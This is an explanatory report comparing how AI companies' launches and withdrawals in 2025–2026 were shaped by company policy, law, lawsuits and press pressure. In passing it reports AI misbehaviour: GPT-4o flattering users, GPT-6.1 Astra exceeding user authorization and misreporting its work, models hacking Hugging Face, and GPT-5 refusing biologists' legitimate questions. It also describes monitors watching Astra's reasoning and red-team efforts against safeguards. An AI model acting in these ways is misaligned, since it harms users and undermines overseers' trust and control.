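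OpenAI's managers could have stopped the update, and they considered doing so. A board safety committee also had the power to delay releases, but this update seems unlikely to have reached it. OpenAI didn't announce the change to users because it thought the change was too subtle.

OpenAI changed the product in response to users' complaints and its own monitoring. It deserves credit for the speed of the reversal and the frankness of its second explanation. The case was easy in one respect, because the flattery was so obvious that users mocked it, and OpenAI might have kept a milder version that people enjoyed.

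### The promise to block launches

OpenAI's May 2025 promise to block launches over a model's behaviour covered hallucination, deception, reliability and personality. The company also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates.

The clearest sign that OpenAI has kept the main promise came 16 months later, when it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorized and for telling them what work it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that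 the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations of these behaviours.

Deception and reliability were both on the 2025 list, so the cancellation is what the promise should look like in practice. But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a warning sign for catastrophic risk, and OpenAI was under heavy pressure about that risk. Its models had hacked Hugging Face in July, and California had opened a formal investigation. The cancellation is much weaker evidence of whether OpenAI would drop a launch because a model was too charming, which it has not publicly done.

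### GPT-4o's withdrawal, return and retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. It reversed the decision within 24 hours after many requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Some had become attached to the model, which was known for trying to please people. OpenAI restored it only for paying subscribers, not free users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

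No rule stopped OpenAI from removing the model or bringing it back, and none required the company to consider whether restoring it was good for the people who missed it most. The reversal shows how strongly users' attachment can affect a company's decisions. Customers who threaten to cancel a subscription have more influence than users who pay nothing, and a company that makes its chatbot less ingratiating may hear first from the users most attached to it.

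On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed time to move creative work to newer models and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The company had since improved its newer models' personality and let users adjust the models' warmth and enthusiasm. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The 0.1% figure probably makes the group still using GPT-4o look smaller than it was. If it refers to all ChatGPT users, most of them couldn't choose GPT-4o because they didn't pay. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users and 50 million consumer subscribers in February 2026, so 0.1% of all users would equal nearly 2% of subscribers. The comparison is rough because it mixes daily and weekly figures.

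OpenAI itself decided to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, though it was facing lawsuits over conversations with the model at the time. Other companies could still pay to use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, so a companion app could keep offering it.

### When the safety framework did add safeguards

When GPT-5 launched in August 2025, by contrast, OpenAI's safety framework did add protections to a model that free users received. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the reasoning version as "High" risk for biological and chemical weapons, without definite proof that it could help a novice make one. Free users could use this version within tight limits.

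The "High" rating meant OpenAI needed safeguards in place before launch. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added two automated monitors. The first picked out conversations about biology, and the second checked whether the answer contained dangerous detail. OpenAI could also ban users who kept seeking such detail. According to the company, outside and internal testers spent about 5,000 hours trying to get past its protections.

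No law required these precautions on launch day. The EU's duties for advanced models had started five days earlier, but the AI Office couldn't yet enforce them. OpenAI therefore took the precautions mainly because of its own policy. They required testers' time and computing power for the monitors, and the model annoyed some biologists by refusing their legitimate questions.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had promised to halt development at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

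OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it tested extra protections, IANS reports. At launch, it limited the model's hacking abilities to defensive work, such as reviewing code for flaws, and blocked it from creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers would get fuller access first, and OpenAI planned to extend that access through Daybreak, a programme for defenders. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes a monitoring system that checks Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it had flagged as high risk.

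These limits cost OpenAI revenue, because security companies would presumably pay for the functions it withheld. The loss is hard to estimate from outside the company. OpenAI still released Astra widely, and not releasing it at all would have cost much more.

By September 2026, SB 53 and the EU's AI Act also gave some of these steps legal backing. But it was still OpenAI that decided the safeguards were good enough, although the AI Office could have restricted the model in Europe.

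OpenAI took far more care with Astra than with the April 2025 update. A company should take more care over a model that can break into well-protected systems, but that doesn't fully explain the difference in procedure. OpenAI had a named threshold for Astra, tests for it and a list of consequences, while for sycophancy it had a sentence in the Model Spec and a few testers who felt that something was off.

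### OpenAI's adult mode

ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" was the clearest example of a company holding back a 2026 launch for users' well-being. Altman announced in October 2025 that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with the chatbot. When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI wasn't the world's "moral police" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

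OpenAI first planned to launch the mode in December 2025 and then in the first quarter of 2026. In March 2026 it shelved the project indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on a *Financial Times* report, gives several reasons:

- Models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios, which OpenAI found hard to filter out.
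- OpenAI's advisers warned of unhealthy attachments with serious effects on mental health. One feared that ChatGPT would become a "sexy suicide coach".
- Some employees couldn't see how the feature served the company's mission.
- Some investors thought the likely revenue too small to justify the damage to OpenAI's reputation.
- The system for estimating users' ages was wrong about 10% of the time.

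The last figure would be more informative if it separated adults misclassified as children, who lose access to a feature, from children misclassified as adults, who gain access to erotica. If the system misclassified one in ten minors, 100,000 of every million users under 18 could have accessed erotica.

OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it wanted to do long-term research on sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding. It also said it was refocusing on other products, the same reason it had given for closing its video app Sora, according to TechSpot. The mode still had no launch date in September 2026, and ChatGPT's limits on erotic content remained, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

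California's companion chatbot law was already in force when OpenAI shelved the mode, but it didn't require companies to assess whether adults became attached to the chatbot. Both OpenAI's managers and the safety committee of the foundation that controls the company could stop the launch, but there is no public sign that the committee did. According to The Next Web, lawsuits, investors and internal dissent are starting to restrain OpenAI together. At least eight lawsuits over deaths were pending, and the company had just told investors they were among its main business risks.

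A scandal at a competitor may also have contributed to OpenAI's decision. Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* connects the decision with the misuse, two months earlier, of xAI's chatbot Grok to "nudify" pictures of real people.

### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched a separate version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17 on 18 August 2026. It automatically places people in this version if they give an age in that range or its systems estimate that they are under 18. The chatbot should not use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Parents can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable. If teenagers seem to be using it to avoid homework, it nudges them towards step-by-step help.

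California's SB 243 already required some of the protections in OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens for known minors. The law requires break reminders every three hours. OpenAI's appear sooner, after 90 minutes of use within a three-hour period, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). No law then in force in the United States required a separate product for teenagers or approval before its launch.

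In 2025, researchers posing as 13-year-olds got ChatGPT to explain how to hide an eating disorder and to write a suicide letter to their parents (Ortutay, 2026, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*). By the time OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, it had added parental controls, families and the state of Florida had sued it (Florida in June 2026), and 42 states were investigating. The lawsuits and investigations seem to best explain the timing of the launch, although the product also builds on work that OpenAI had been doing since 2025.

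It isn't clear how much the launch changed in practice. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that Common Sense Media rated the product an "unacceptable risk" in October after it failed in five areas of the group's tests. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that some promised protections weren't working. OpenAI disputes Common Sense Media's methods for testing parental alerts. Eight states sued about a week later, so the new version didn't protect OpenAI from further cases. ChatGPT for Teens remains available.

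### Character.AI's ban and bankruptcy

Character.AI went further than OpenAI. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It first limited these conversations to two hours a day, then ended them on 25 November, offering other features such as interactive stories instead.

Character.AI was facing several lawsuits by families, including the Garcia case, when it announced its ban on chats for teenagers. The FTC had demanded information from it in September. Governor Newsom had signed SB 243 two weeks before the announcement, and the day before the announcement two senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators as reasons for the ban. SB 243 was not yet in force and would have let teenagers keep chatting, so the ban went further than the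 law required. This suggests that lawsuits and investigations were the main pressure.

Fewer than 10% of Character.AI's users had reported being under 18, so by that count the ban removed only a small part of its audience. The true share was probably higher, since children can lie about their age. The company also had lawsuits to pay for and much larger competitors, so one can't conclude that the ban ruined it.

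Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, some of them very intimate. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction for more than $32 million. The company was once valued at over $1 billion. A court still has to approve the sale. Character.AI says the service will continue and the new owner will receive adults' data, but not the accounts or data of users under 18.

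### Meta's guidelines for its chatbots

In August 2025, Reuters revealed an internal Meta document that set out what the company's chatbots could say. One rule allowed them to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document.

The people who could have stopped this had therefore approved it. Companion chatbot laws weren't yet in force in California or New York, and Meta's framework for advanced AI covered catastrophic risks. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said the passages on children were mistaken. It removed them after Reuters asked about them, clearly because of press pressure.

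Meta's later changes are harder to explain. Within two weeks of the report, a senator opened an inquiry and 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies. At the end of August, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or have romantic conversations with teenagers, and in October it announced new parental controls. In January 2026, it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready, but would still let them use its general assistant. That announcement came days before New Mexico's child safety trial against Meta began.

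### xAI's companions and the Grok images

In July 2025, xAI added animated companions to its Grok app, at first for paying subscribers. The best known was Ani, a flirtatious anime-style character who became more explicit as users kept talking to her. At the time, Apple's App Store rated the app for ages 12 and over.

No law required xAI to test whether people became dependent on Ani. xAI's managers could have stopped the launch, and Apple and Google could have removed the app from their stores. Instead, xAI added more companions. The FTC's September 2025 study of companion chatbots covered xAI but couldn't force it to change its companions. SB 243 has applied to companions like Ani since January 2026, but it allows them to flirt with adults.

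Grok's image tools drew a faster response. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X used Grok to edit photos of women, and sometimes children, to remove or shrink their clothes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

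On 9 January, X limited Grok's image tools on its platform to paying subscribers. Critics said this merely turned the abuse into a paid feature. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January. Two days later, California announced an investigation, and X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Reporters soon found that the separate Grok app could still make such pictures.

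Grok's is the only consumer launch in the comparison for which a law, the EU's Digital Services Act, may have required a risk assessment before release. The Commission's investigation, opened on 26 January, covers whether X did one. If X didn't, the duty failed to prevent the harm, although it gave the Commission a ground for acting afterwards. The AI Act's ban on generating intimate images of people without their consent, in force since 2 December 2026, addresses such misuse much more specifically.

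### The launches compared

The last column gives what came before each change and seems most likely to have caused it.

| Launch or decision | Main rules and pledges that day | Required before release | Who could have stopped it | What the change followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI's Model Spec and launch checks | Safety tests, but none for flattery | OpenAI's managers | **Press and user pressure:** reversed within days |
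| GPT-4o's return, August 2025 | No specific rule | Nothing specific | OpenAI's managers | **Press and user pressure:** paying users protested |
| GPT-4o's retirement, February 2026 | No specific rule | Not applicable | OpenAI's managers | **Company policy:** few users left |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | OpenAI's safety framework | Protections against biological and chemical misuse | OpenAI's managers and board | **Company policy:** extra safeguards |
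| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Safety framework, SB 53, EU AI Act | Safeguards and published reports | OpenAI and its foundation; the AI Office in the EU | **Company policy**, partly backed by a **legal duty** |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelled September 2026 | Same as GPT-6 Astra | Same as GPT-6 Astra | Same as GPT-6 Astra | **Company policy**, during an investigation |
| Adult mode, shelved March 2026 | SB 243, OpenAI's pledges on teenagers | No test of adults' attachment | OpenAI and its foundation | **Company policy**, after objections from advisers, staff and investors |
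| ChatGPT for Teens, August 2026 | SB 243, OpenAI's pledges on teenagers | Some protections for known minors | OpenAI and its foundation | **Lawsuits and investigations**, partly a **legal duty** |
| Character.AI's ban, November 2025 | Consumer protection and injury law | Nothing specific | Character.AI's managers | **Lawsuits and investigations** |
| Meta's guidelines, August 2025 | Meta's internal rules | Internal approval, which staff gave | Meta's managers | **Press and user pressure**, then **investigations** |
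| xAI's companions, July 2025 | App store rules, consumer protection law | Nothing specific by law | xAI's managers, app stores | No clear change |
| Grok images, January 2026 | Digital Services Act, for Grok on X | A risk assessment, if the impact was likely to be critical | xAI's managers | **Press and user pressure**, then **investigations** |

A legal duty appears in the last column only twice and was never the main cause of a change. With Astra, the law mostly required OpenAI to follow and disclose its own rules, while with ChatGPT for Teens it set a minimum that OpenAI exceeded. Lawsuits and investigations seem to have had more influence, especially in cases involving children, where companies faced both grieving families and attorneys general.

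Company policy had its strongest effect when a dangerous capability was involved. It also stopped the adult mode, but objections from investors and advisers seem to have mattered more in that case than any written threshold.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

The timing of a company's decision is weak evidence of what caused it. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its leaders signed the White House Accord, and Meta announced its pause for teenagers shortly before a trial. Either company might have done the same without the accord or the trial. The companies' own explanations help, but the companies have reasons to present a decision they were forced into as one they made freely. Internal messages released in lawsuits may eventually show why they made some of these decisions.

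Laws can also change products before taking effect. New York legislators had been working since January 2026 on a bill to stop chatbots from claiming to have human emotions when talking to children. OpenAI's chatbot for teenagers had much the same restriction in August, two months before the governor signed the bill. OpenAI may have been preparing for the law, responding to lawsuits or following its experts' advice, and the table doesn't show which of these motives led to the restriction.

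The public rarely learns about cancelled launches. It knows about the adult mode because Altman announced it before OpenAI had worked out how to build it. If a company tests a clingy persona on a few thousand users, dislikes the results and deletes it, outsiders will probably never hear about it. Companies may therefore hold back more than this comparison suggests. They may also release many small changes that increase dependence without attracting attention, and the comparison leaves those out too. Because all the cases here made the news, press pressure looks more important than it is across all launches.

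Most of the 2025 launches came before the laws that might have applied to them, so they aren't evidence that those laws are ineffective. New York's ban on chatbots flattering children and OpenAI's main duties under the Digital Services Act both start in January 2027. A sycophantic update released after that would be a much better test of them than the one OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.
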